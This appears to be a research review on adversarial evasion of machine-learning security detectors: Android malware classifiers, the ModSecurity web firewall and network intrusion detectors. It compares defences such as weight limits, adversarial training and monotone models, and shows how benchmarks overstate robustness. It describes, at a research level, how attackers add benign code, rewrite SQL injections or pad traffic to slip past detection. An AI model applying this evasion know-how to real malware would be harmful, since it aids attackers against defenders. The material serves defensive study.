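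Build failures are probably a bigger problem for researchers than for malware authors. A researcher has to take apart a finished app and put it back together, while a malware author has the source code and can make the changes there. The malware author also knows which parts of the program do the damage and can test whether they still work.

Some recent papers still test attacks only on feature vectors. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, used one language model to add Drebin features to a malware sample and another to judge whether the result looked malicious. They report success rates of up to 97% after an average of three attempts. They only add features, which they say preserves the malware's function, but they never build an app from the altered vector. The 97% is not comparable with the results in the table.

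### What limiting the weights still achieved

Sec-SVM made evasion more expensive in some attacks and not in others. The table compares it with the standard SVM, using *DroidBreaker*'s measurements.

| | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights known, individual changes: features changed | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Weights known, copied code: features the attack planned to change | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Weights known, copied code: features it actually changed | 20.7 | 26.6 |
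| Weights unknown, ten queries: older apps that evaded | 94% | 96% |
| Weights unknown, ten queries: newer apps that evaded | 95% | 95% |

An attacker who makes individual changes needs about six times as many against Sec-SVM as against the standard SVM, which is close to the ratio of 7.5 in the 2017 Drebin study. When the attacker copies in code instead, the ratio is 2.7 for the planned changes but only 1.3 for the actual ones, because the supporting code adds roughly 15 further features whichever detector the attacker faces.

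Sec-SVM loses its advantage over the standard SVM when the attacker can only query the detector. This attacker could submit altered apps and see the detector's score, but not its features or weights. It could make up to 300 changes to each app. The altered apps differed from the originals in about 330 components on average across all the detectors tested, and they were less than 1% larger. If an attacker can make a few hundred changes this easily, it hardly matters that evading Sec-SVM takes a few more than evading the standard SVM.

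These percentages count every altered app that evaded detection, whether or not it still worked. *DroidBreaker* multiplies each rate by the share of apps that passed the behaviour test, and estimates that 86% to 88% both evaded detection and still worked. AdvDroidZero evaded the linear detectors with 84% to 89% of the older apps after 40 queries, but the same adjustment lowers this to about half. On the newer apps, the rate was only 31% to 33%, or under 20% after the adjustment.

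Demontis and colleagues had hoped that a working app would be difficult to alter in fifteen or more chosen ways. *DroidBreaker*'s results contradict this, at least for apps that are not packed and detectors that examine code without running it. Weight limits force attackers to make more changes, but they protect the detector only if each change is difficult or risks breaking the malware.

The researchers also tried the query-based attack on about 70 commercial scanners through VirusTotal, a website that runs a file past many anti-virus products. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the altered versions. Signing the apps again with a different certificate, without changing the code, lowered the figure to 22%, so more than a third of the drop required no attack on a classifier. In every malware family, the altered apps still set off at least six scanners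 on average. The vendors' methods are unknown, so the result is weak evidence about linear detectors in particular.

### Which features of network traffic an attacker controls

Many network intrusion detectors examine flows instead of the content of messages, partly because much traffic is encrypted. A flow is a summary of an exchange between two machines, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden. This attacker can lengthen an exchange by adding delays, or increase the number of bytes sent by adding redundant data.

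How much more of the traffic the attacker controls depends on who runs the other machine. If the infected computer is reporting to the attacker's server, the attacker can choose the timing and size of messages in both directions. If it is scanning or breaking into someone else's server, that server determines the size of its replies, and the speeds of the server and the network affect their timing. The attacker can influence the size and timing of the replies by sending different requests, but can't set them.

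An attack's purpose also limits the changes an attacker can make. A program that guesses passwords can wait longer between attempts, but then it makes fewer guesses per hour. It can add padding to its messages, but it can't leave out the bytes that carry the guess.

Protocols and measuring tools impose further limits. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes, and that some tools cap the recorded duration of a flow. A feature-space attack that ignores these limits can produce feature values that no real traffic could have.

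Flow features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow lasts 4 seconds and carries 2,000 bytes, a rate of 500 bytes per second. Adding 4 seconds of delay doubles the duration and halves the rate to 250. If a linear detector has a weight of −0.3 for each second of duration and −0.002 for each byte per second, the longer duration lowers the score by 1.2, but the lower rate raises it by 0.5, so the score falls by only 0.7. Changing the duration in the feature vector without changing the rate would lower the score by the full 1.2, but no real flow of 2,000 bytes could have both values.

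One response is to train the detector only on features that attackers can't manipulate. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues warn in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2019) that this lowers detection when attackers aren't trying to evade the detector, because the discarded features were useful.

### What the attacker can learn about a network detector

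Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) are more sceptical about what the attacker knows than about whether the attacker can alter traffic. An outsider can guess some of the features, since most detectors use similar ones. But the weights are on a well-protected machine, and an attacker who could break into it would have easier ways to avoid detection than altering traffic.

Attackers also have difficulty querying a network detector. Its alerts go to an administrator's console, and the attacker may learn of one only days later, when someone shuts down the infected computer. Each query also sends more suspicious traffic. The paper identifies three exceptions: the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the attacker gets into its logs, or the attacker buys the same commercial product and tests it privately. Even in the last case, the victim may have configured the product differently.

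Apruzzese and colleagues describe the most realistic attacker as one who alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback from the detector and no access to the training data. Few of the attacks they surveyed fit that description. One that did, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in 2019, lowered detection from 99.9% to 70% by changing the content of packets. A 2019 attack by Wu and colleagues evaded botnet detectors in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues considered this attack realistic but harder to carry out, because it needed the detector's answers.

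These obstacles exist because the attacker cannot access the detector, so they disappear when the defender installs it on users' devices, as with Drebin. In 2016, Liang and colleagues attacked the phishing filter built into Google Chrome, which anyone could query without limit by opening a web page. They worked out its most important features and disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

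### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and other researchers later looked for attackers who use a model's gradient, the list of how much each input affects the score, to calculate the best change. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they found none and summed up their finding as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same view for network intrusions and adds that the most practical attacks are blind, meaning simple changes made without knowing or querying the model. This claim also suits that paper's proposal to do without resource-intensive defences.

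The absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody does this. Defenders mostly study the attacks they catch, and they can't tell from a file or a flow how its author chose the changes. An attacker also doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. *DroidBreaker*'s query-based attack works similarly.

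The distinction matters less for a linear detector than for a neural network. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w, which is the same for every input, so an attacker who has worked out which features look benign has already estimated it. A spammer who copies words from news articles does this without computing a gradient.

Truly blind changes, like the random dictionary words that Lowd and Meek tried, are a much smaller threat to a linear detector.

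## What else makes a linear detector more robust, and at what cost?

Engineers have cut evasion sharply by training linear detectors on disguised attacks, and have stopped some attacks altogether by forbidding negative weights. Both remedies protect only against the kinds of change the engineer allowed for, and both usually make detection somewhat worse when nobody is trying to evade it. There is less evidence for two other remedies, predicting the attacker's response mathematically and relying on features that are hard to change.

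### Predicting the attacker's reply

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer pays a cost for each change to a message and gains from each message that gets through, so the spammer disguises a message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than the gain. The spammer knows the filter, which uses naive Bayes, and the designer knows the spammer's costs and gains. The designer can therefore work out how the spammer would disguise each spam message, and have the filter treat exactly those disguised messages as more likely to be spam.

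Against detector A, an attacker who can only add features disguises the attack that has features 1 to 5 by adding features 6 and 7, which brings its score to −0.4. A defender who has worked this out can flag any input with exactly features 1 to 7, provided few benign inputs have that same set of features. The corrected detector is no longer linear, because it flags this input but may pass others with scores closer to zero.

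In the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the corrected filter did far better than ordinary naive Bayes, but the spammer in their model adapts only to the original filter. A spammer who knew about the correction could also add feature 8, and the defender would have to correct the detector again.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) lets the attacker delete up to K features from any input, instead of assigning a cost to changes. Training minimises the hinge loss after the most harmful deletions. For a malicious input, these remove the K features with the largest positive weights among those present. With K = 2, the attack's score falls from 3.0 to 0 on detector A, but only to 1.4 on detector B, whose weights are spread evenly. The resulting hinge loss is 1.0 on A and 0 on B.

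For a benign input, the most harmful deletions remove the features with the most negative weights, so the method also discourages reliance on a few strongly benign words. But it doesn't model a spammer who adds such words, as the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments did. Globerson and Roweis tried the method on spam and handwritten digits.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) dealt with the weakness in the 2004 model by changing the order of play. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the defender commits to a set of weights, the attacker sees them and replies, and the defender chooses the weights with that reply in mind. The attacker weighs the benefit of a change against its cost. In a simple version, the attacker minimises

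f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² / 2τ

where a larger τ means that changes are cheaper. The best reply is δ = −τw, which lowers the score by τ‖w‖₂². If τ is 0.2, the attack scoring 3.0 falls to about 0.6 on detector A, 1.7 on B and −1.5 on C.

In this game, the attacker makes larger changes when the detector's weights are large, because each unit of change moves the score further. A fixed budget instead allows the same amount of change against every detector. In the simple version of the game, halving all the weights and the constant halves the size of the attacker's change, even though the decision boundary stays where it was. This is odd because a real attacker wants to get past the threshold and has no reason to care about the score beyond that.

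Each of these models depends on the designer's guess of the spammer's costs, K or τ. A wrong guess prepares the detector for an attack that nobody makes. The squared cost in the last example also favours many tiny changes, which are impossible when features are either present or absent.

### Training a web firewall on disguised attacks

Adversarial training avoids some of this guesswork by running a real attack tool and training on what it produces. The best test of adversarial training on linear detectors involves ModSecurity, an open-source firewall that blocks suspicious requests to a website. ModSecurity usually runs with the Core Rule Set, in which each rule detects a known attack pattern. Each rule is worth 2 to 5 points, depending on how serious the attack is, and ModSecurity blocks a request if the rules it triggers add up to enough points. This makes ModSecurity a linear detector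 whose weights experts chose by hand.

Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, replaced the hand-set points with learned weights. They used the 60 rules for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a request, and trained on 40,000 examples, half benign and half malicious. With every rule switched on and false positives at 1%, an SVM raised the detection rate from 68.6% to 99.0%.

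That comparison overstates the SVM's advantage, because ModSecurity does better with fewer rules. Its default setting uses only 20 rules and caught 92.5% of attacks. Learning improved on that by about seven percentage points.

Learning the weights also introduced a new weakness. Some rules received negative weights because they fired more often on legitimate requests in the training data. Triggering one of these rules can make an attack look less suspicious, which cannot happen with hand-set points because every additional rule triggered raises the request's score.

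Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, tested learned weights against an attacker. They used WAF-A-MoLE, a tool that rewrites an SQL injection without changing what it does, submits each version to the firewall and keeps the versions that lower the score. It could make up to 2,000 queries per attack. Their training loop had three steps:

1. Fit the weights to ordinary benign and malicious examples.
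2. Take 5,000 of the malicious examples and have the tool disguise each one against those weights.
3. Fit the weights again, with the disguised examples labelled as malicious.

They ran this loop once, then ran the tool again against each finished detector, so the test attacks were adaptive and were not in the retrained detector's training data.

The table shows detection rates at 1% false positives with all rules switched on. In one dataset, a program generated the benign queries from a restricted grammar. In the other, the benign requests were based on real traffic. The capped SVM limits the size of every weight, as Sec-SVM does.

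| Detector | Generated queries, no attack | Generated queries, attacked | Real traffic, no attack | Real traffic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, hand-set points | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| SVM with L1 penalty | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Capped SVM | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
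| Random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

Adversarial training raised the L1 SVM's detection rate under attack by 19 points on one dataset and 24 on the other, and lowered its ordinary detection rate by at most 1.5 points. Capping the weights was almost enough by itself on real traffic, but on the generated queries the capped SVM did worse under attack than the L1 SVM. Floris and colleagues treat a cap as equivalent to adversarial training on feature vectors, but the two are exactly equivalent only if all the training examples share one attack budget.

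The paper's headline figure, an 85% improvement in robustness, is a relative gain from a random forest, which isn't a linear detector. It compares the 84.9% that the random forest caught with the 45.9% that ModSecurity caught at its best setting. That is a gain of 39 percentage points, and the best linear detector gained 37. The threshold for the generated queries depended on only 20 of the 2,000 benign examples in the test set.

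Floris and colleagues also found that the tool's rewriting made more than a third of the rules less likely to fire, and that the ordinary SVM had put most of its positive weight on those rules. After adversarial training, the SVM spread its weight more widely and favoured rules that the tool couldn't evade or that its rewriting triggered by accident. Some negative weights remained, and Floris and colleagues partly blame them for the attacks that still got through.

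The main objection is that the same tool supplied both the training and the test attacks. An attacker who rewrites queries in other ways might do much better, and this experiment doesn't measure how much better.

### Hardening malware detectors

McFadden and colleagues tested that objection on Android malware. Their attack program, REPLICANT, learns by trial and error which pieces of benign code to add to an app. They hardened each detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attack program against the detector, added every disguised app that evaded detection to the training data, and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened other detectors with the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most.

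They then attacked the hardened detectors with both methods, assuming attackers with full access. The table shows the share of malware that evaded the two linear detectors, counting only malware that all the detectors had caught before the attacks.

| Detector and attack | Hardened on learned attacks | Hardened on greedy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM, learned attack | 9.8% | 99.9% |
| Standard SVM, greedy attack | 10.1% | 100% |
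| Sec-SVM, learned attack | 8.9% | 48.4% |
| Sec-SVM, greedy attack | 9.3% | 49.3% |

Fifteen rounds of training on the greedy attack did not make the standard SVM more robust, even against that attack. McFadden and colleagues explain that the greedy attack concentrates on a few pieces of code in each round, while a program that is still learning tries many combinations. This lack of variety probably hurts a linear detector most. Retraining makes the pieces used in one round less useful to the attacker, but the next greedy attack succeeds with other pieces that have become the most useful.

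In the first month of testing, hardening lowered the standard SVM's F1 score from 81.7 to 73.7 and Sec-SVM's from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years without updates, it lowered the standard SVM's average only from 25.8 to 25.0 and raised Sec-SVM's from 24.7 to 32.2. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the disguised samples exposed most of their detectors to variation that also helped as apps changed. But with scores this low, even a hardened detector is of little use if left without updates for three years.

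The protection depended heavily on which pieces of code the attacker had. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues used adversarial training to harden seven detectors, linear and nonlinear, with only half of the available pieces. An attacker with the same half evaded them 8.7% of the time on average, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with the full set. The training had protected the detectors against particular additions rather than additions in general.

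Updating a hardened detector can also undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on newly labelled apps, evasion by their original attack programs rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly disguised malware to each monthly update kept evasion at 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0, compared with 49.8 for ordinary updates. These evasion rates are optimistically low because the attack programs stayed fixed. New programs trained against hardened detectors evaded them about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed ones.

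### Choosing features that are hard to change

A designer can also consider evasion when choosing features. Zhang and colleagues, who defined the hardness of evasion as the average number of changes an attacker needs, proposed choosing the set of features that maximises

accuracy + λ · hardness of evasion

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for security. Suppose one set of words gives 97% accuracy and takes two changes to evade, while another gives 96% and takes five. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 0.99 and 1.01, so the designer chooses the second set.

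Zhang and colleagues found in spam tests that detectors with features chosen this way were harder to evade than detectors with features chosen for accuracy alone. They also warned that ordinary feature selection can make evasion easier, which fits the earlier finding that sparse detectors depend on a few features.

The method is slow because it has to train a detector and attack it for every set of features it tests. Choosing 100 of Drebin's 545,000 original features one at a time would take more than 50 million rounds of training and attack. Engineers would need to shorten the list with a faster method first, and that method might discard the features that are hardest to change.

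In the ModSecurity experiments, the capped SVM was more robust with fewer features, although the experiments were not designed to test this. Its features are rules from the Core Rule Set, which has four levels, each adding rules to the one below. On the generated queries, it caught 76.7% of disguised attacks with the rules up to level 2 but only 58.7% with all the rules. The extra rules raised its detection rate on undisguised attacks by less than two percentage points. Floris and colleagues suggest that the detector came to rely on patterns that the attacker could remove.

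The effect did not hold for the L1 SVM, which did slightly better under attack with all the rules than with level 2. For the capped SVM, adversarial training with all the rules worked better than discarding some, and the detector then caught 81.8% of disguised attacks. Reweighting the doubtful rules instead of removing them kept whatever evidence they provided.

That loss is the main objection to relying only on hard-to-change features, and the manifest-only version of Sec-SVM had the same loss. Also, some features, such as an app's permissions, are hard to remove but easy to add.

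### Forbidding negative weights

If an attacker can only add features, the engineer can defeat every attack by allowing no negative weights. The detector is then monotone, meaning that adding features can never lower its score, no matter how many the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows.

Suppose an engineer sets detector A's five negative weights to zero. The attack with features 1 to 5 still scores 3.0, and adding features can no longer lower that score. But a benign input with features 1 and 6, which used to score −1.4, now scores 1.0 and causes a false alarm. To avoid this, the engineer has to lower b from −1 to about −2.1. An attack with only features 2 to 5, which scored 1.0 on the original detector, then scores −0.1, so the detector misses it even when the attacker adds nothing to disguise it.

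The detector can no longer discount a suspicious feature because of the other features that appear with it. Incer and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this loss on Windows programs, using decision trees with the same restriction. Herzog and colleagues report that the restriction lowered the detection rate by about 13%, which Incer and colleagues regarded as the trade-off for security.

Some of this trade-off seems unavoidable. According to Herzog and colleagues, a 2025 proof by Gimenez and colleagues shows that any detector robust to additions amounts to a monotone classifier, possibly on transformed features. However, the restriction only needs to cover features that an attacker can add. The engineer can keep a negative weight on a benign feature that is hard to forge, such as a valid signature from a known developer.

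### MalSets and the comparison of detector types

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity. They observed that enough benign features can cancel any amount of malicious evidence in a linear detector's sum. Neural networks that use the same features first compute similar sums and have the same weakness.

MalSets replaces the sum with a maximum. A text encoder converts each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small neural network reduces the list to 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value that any of the app's features produced. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score.

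The test used 224,965 apps from Google Play. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Five attackers could each add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps:

- One chose pieces at random.
- One chose at random among pieces that changed features the detector used.
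- Two used the detector's score to guide their choices.
- One knew the whole detector and chose the most useful piece each time.

The table gives results for the random attacker and the fully informed one. The evasion rates are for malware that the detector caught before the attack, and the last column counts malware that evaded detection as missed.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, random pieces | Evaded, fully informed | F1, fully informed attack |
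|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (standard SVM) | 30.5 | 66.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 68.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Linear, no negative weights | 23.6 | 0% | 0% | 23.6 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 78.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 67.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 49.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Neural network, no negative weights | 13.1 | 0% | 0% | 13.1 |
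| MalSets without the monotone final step | 48.1 | 46.9% | 96.5% | 2.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 |

Tree-based and neural detectors were better than linear ones at ordinary detection but gave no protection against the informed attacker. Sec-SVM also gave no protection when the attacker could add 100 pieces of code, and only the monotone detectors withstood the attack.

The random attacker's pieces came from benign apps, so even a random choice tends to add features that detectors associate with benign software. This is more like copying words from legitimate text, so the attacker's success doesn't contradict Lowd and Meek's finding that random words don't help a spammer.

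MalSets had by far the highest F1 score among the monotone detectors, mainly because it started from a better detector. Its monotone final step still lowered its score by 9.7 points. Herzog and colleagues describe this loss as the smallest because it was 20% of the original score, compared with 23% for the linear detector. In points, the linear detector lost less, at 6.9.

Part of that advantage comes from MalSets' ability to use features that weren't in its training data. In the test period, 85% of the distinct feature names had never occurred in the training year. The other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features and ignored the rest, while MalSets could interpret new names from their text. Using more features matters more for monotone detectors, because they can't tell malware from a benign app that has all the same features and some others. Herzog and colleagues found that this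 problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list but only 3% when the detector could use every feature.

The maximum mattered less for robustness than the comparison between sums and maxima suggests. When Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum of non-negative contributions, no attack succeeded, and the F1 score was 36.3 instead of 38.4. When they kept the maximum but left out the monotone final step, the informed attacker evaded the detector almost every time. Sums are therefore safe against additions as long as none of their terms are negative.

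A defender who can label disguised malware quickly may also get much of the benefit without the monotone restriction. In a further test, the informed attacker disguised all the malware, and the disguised apps could enter the monthly updates. The unrestricted version of MalSets scored 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. When the attacker disguised each app further, so that the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labelling, the unrestricted version fell to 30.3. The standard SVM scored zero in both cases, even with monthly updates.

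MalSets also loses some advantages of a linear detector. It has to encode every feature's name, and its 200 maxima are harder to explain to a user than a list of weighted permissions. The encoder can be simple, though. In the unrestricted version, encodings based on short runs of letters worked about as well as OpenAI's text-embedding model.

### What happens when attackers remove features

The guarantee covers only added features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove features or obfuscate code to hide them, but they did not test either. If an attacker can do either, a monotone detector may be easier to evade than the one it replaced. In the earlier example, where the engineer set detector A's negative weights to zero and b to −2.1, the attack with features 1 to 5 scores 1.9. Removing feature 1 lowers the score to −0.1, and the attack evades detection. The original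 detector would still have caught the attack after the same removal, with a score of 1.0.

ModSecurity's hand-set points are all positive, so setting off more rules can never help an attacker. Yet WAF-A-MoLE cut its detection rate from 75.7% to 30.9% on the dataset with real traffic, and it can only have done so by rewriting attacks until some rules stopped firing. Forbidding negative weights is therefore a good defence only when the attacker can't rewrite the attack to avoid the features that give it away.

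## Why do benchmark scores overstate performance under attack?

Benchmark scores overstate performance under attack because most benchmarks contain no adaptive attacker and their data often make even ordinary detection look easier than it is. A detector can score well by memorising errors and duplicates in the data. Random splits put the same attacks in both the training and test sets. Attacks also make up a far larger share of the test data than of real traffic, so the scores don't show how many of a detector's alarms would be false in practice. Researchers who do simulate an attacker often choose one that is too weak or makes impossible changes.

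### Errors and copies in the data

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used collections of network traffic for testing intrusion detectors. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in 2017 on a test network with simulated users and attacks. A program called CICFlowMeter then summarised the packets as flows, with about 80 features each.

The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists faults that users have reported in this collection and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including duplicated features and packets, wrongly built flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. In 2021, Engelen and colleagues traced some faults to CICFlowMeter. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), they found that a timing flaw made the program end connections incorrectly. A flow that ends at the wrong point has the wrong duration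 and byte count, so a detector trained on it learns partly from the program's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues measured how common such errors were in both collections and released improved versions in 2022. The improved CIC-IDS2017 still contains many duplicates. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,746 exact copies from about 2.1 million flows, or 18%. If every flow occurred twice and a random 70% went into training, about 70% of the test flows would have an exact copy in the training data, and a detector could classify those correctly by memorisation alone.

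*Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers test on different versions of CIC-IDS2017, and that some leave out whole classes of traffic. Two published scores on this benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

### Features that identify the test network

Even correct data can produce inflated scores. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) lists common mistakes that inflate results. One is data snooping, where a detector benefits from information it would not have in use. Another is relying on features that correlate with attacks in the test data but have nothing to do with attacking.

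Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, give an example of the second mistake. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live counter, which starts at a fixed value, often 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and drops by one at each router. In UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, different machines produced the benign and the malicious traffic. A detector can use the counter to identify which machine sent a flow, and a linear detector could do this with one large weight. An attacker using a different machine would then evade the detector without trying to.

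Atif and Ali trained detectors on one network and tested them on the same network and on a second one. They removed suspicious features in three stages:

| Features removed | F1, same network | F1, second network | Attacks missed, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| Also TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

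The three detectors score almost identically on the first network, but two of them are useless on the second. The score of 0.812 is probably optimistic, because Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by how well it did on the second network, so that network was no longer an independent test.

Scores on the same network also did not predict which type of detector would do better on another network or under attack. Atif and Ali compared XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with RoBERTa, a language model that received each flow as text. The two tied on the same network, but XGBoost led by 15 points of F1 on the second network, and RoBERTa led by about 17 points against evasion attacks of medium strength. Similarly, *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) found that two small neural networks were among the best detectors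 on an unfamiliar network but the least robust to evasion, though its evasion test used only 100 inputs per detector and a single run.

### Random splits and the passage of time

A random split puts old and new examples in both the training and the test data, but a detector in use can only learn from the past. TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019, therefore requires every training app to be older than every test app. It also requires the benign and malicious test apps to come from the same period, because otherwise a detector might learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from benign software.

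In experiments by McFadden and colleagues, the standard SVM's performance declined steeply over time, which showed that time can matter more than any choice of penalty.

Random splits can also inflate scores on network traffic, because a single port scan or flood produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and some end up in both the training and test sets. Zaro measured the effect by training three detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing them on the latest 30%. The detection rate of a neural network fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, while a random forest and XGBoost lost less than one point. Thresholds set to flag 1% of benign traffic flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of the later benign traffic.

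The random split also made the neural network look more robust. Under the strongest attack in this comparison, it caught 90.9% of malicious flows with the random split but only 80.3% with the split by time. Even the split by time is a mild test, because all the traffic came from the same five days and every type of attack occurred in both parts. Atif and Ali cite a harder test by Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024), who split their data by date so that the later part contained new attacks. In that test, the weighted accuracy of a fine-tuned language model fell from 98% to 79%.

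### When attacks are rare

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, and 100 of them belong to attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign flows raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are genuine. If attacks made up half of the flows, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be genuine. With only 100 attack flows a day, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be genuine.

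When attacks are rare, evasion is also hard to notice from the number of alerts. If attackers disguised their traffic well enough to halve the detection rate, the daily total would fall only from 10,098 alerts to about 10,049.

Test data seldom contain a realistic proportion of attacks. Atif and Ali used two collections of flows, one with about 4% attacks and the other with 12%, and raised both to 50% so that differences in proportion would not affect their comparison. They warn that their precision figures, the share of alerts that are genuine, are useful only for comparing detectors.

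With so many attacks in the test, even a useless detector can get a reasonable F1 score. On the second network, RoBERTa flagged up to 78% of benign flows, yet its F1 score looked moderate. A program that flagged every flow would score 0.67 if half of the flows were attacks, but about 0.0002 if there were 100 attacks in a million flows.

The area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate has a similar weakness if it covers every possible threshold. Zaro tested XGBoost on port scans after removing all port scans from its training data. The area was 0.949 out of a possible 1, but the detector caught only 10% of the scans at a 1% false-positive rate. It scored most scans above most benign flows, but below the highest-scoring 1% of those flows.

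### Simulated attacks that are too weak or impossible

A weak simulated attack makes a detector look more robust than it is, while one that would be impossible in real traffic may make it look less robust. In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha (2023) complains that researchers have often copied attacks from image recognition with little or no regard for the limits of network traffic.

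The studies below repeatedly use two of these copied attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that increases the detector's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. For a neural network, PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) found that PGD reduced accuracy less than FGSM did, though both attacks were allowed to shift each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The paper's new adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 31.5% under FGSM and 33.2% under PGD, and an older adversarially trained network kept 27.0% and 28.7%. This may be because PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random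 starting point, while FGSM moved it by the full 0.3. The PGD scores therefore probably overstate how robust both networks are.

Even a small shift can produce a flow that no real traffic could match, although Nasir and colleagues argue that limiting the size of each shift keeps the traffic valid.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some researchers alter known attacks to stand in for previously unseen (zero-day) attacks. Zaro originally planned to do this too, and removed whole families of attack from the training data only as a check. The altered attacks failed that check, and the study became about the mismatch between them and the removed families.

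The study compared four detectors on the improved CIC-IDS2017 data: a random forest, XGBoost, a 1D convolutional neural network, and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign flows and repeated the experiment with five random samples of the data.

The simulated attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size and timing of the packets it sent. It could not change the server's replies or the TCP flags. Zaro converted the features to a logarithmic scale, divided each by its standard deviation, and let the attacker shift each scaled value by up to 0.2. For a typical feature, this multiplies or divides the original value by up to about 1.9. A separate stress test allowed shifts of 0.5, or a factor of about 5, which Zaro did not consider realistic.

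The attacks included FGSM, PGD and a method that queries the detector and keeps every change that lowers the score. Because decision trees have no useful gradient, Zaro also wrote a search that tries values on either side of the trees' thresholds. The table gives the detection rate under whichever attack worked best.

| | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
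| Known attacks, shifts up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Known attacks, shifts up to 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Families absent from training, average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Every detector did much better on altered versions of known attacks than on new attack families, with gaps ranging from 24 points for the random forest to 72 for FT-Transformer. The two tree-based detectors were equally robust, but the random forest caught almost twice as large a share of the new attacks, so robustness was not enough to tell which was better.

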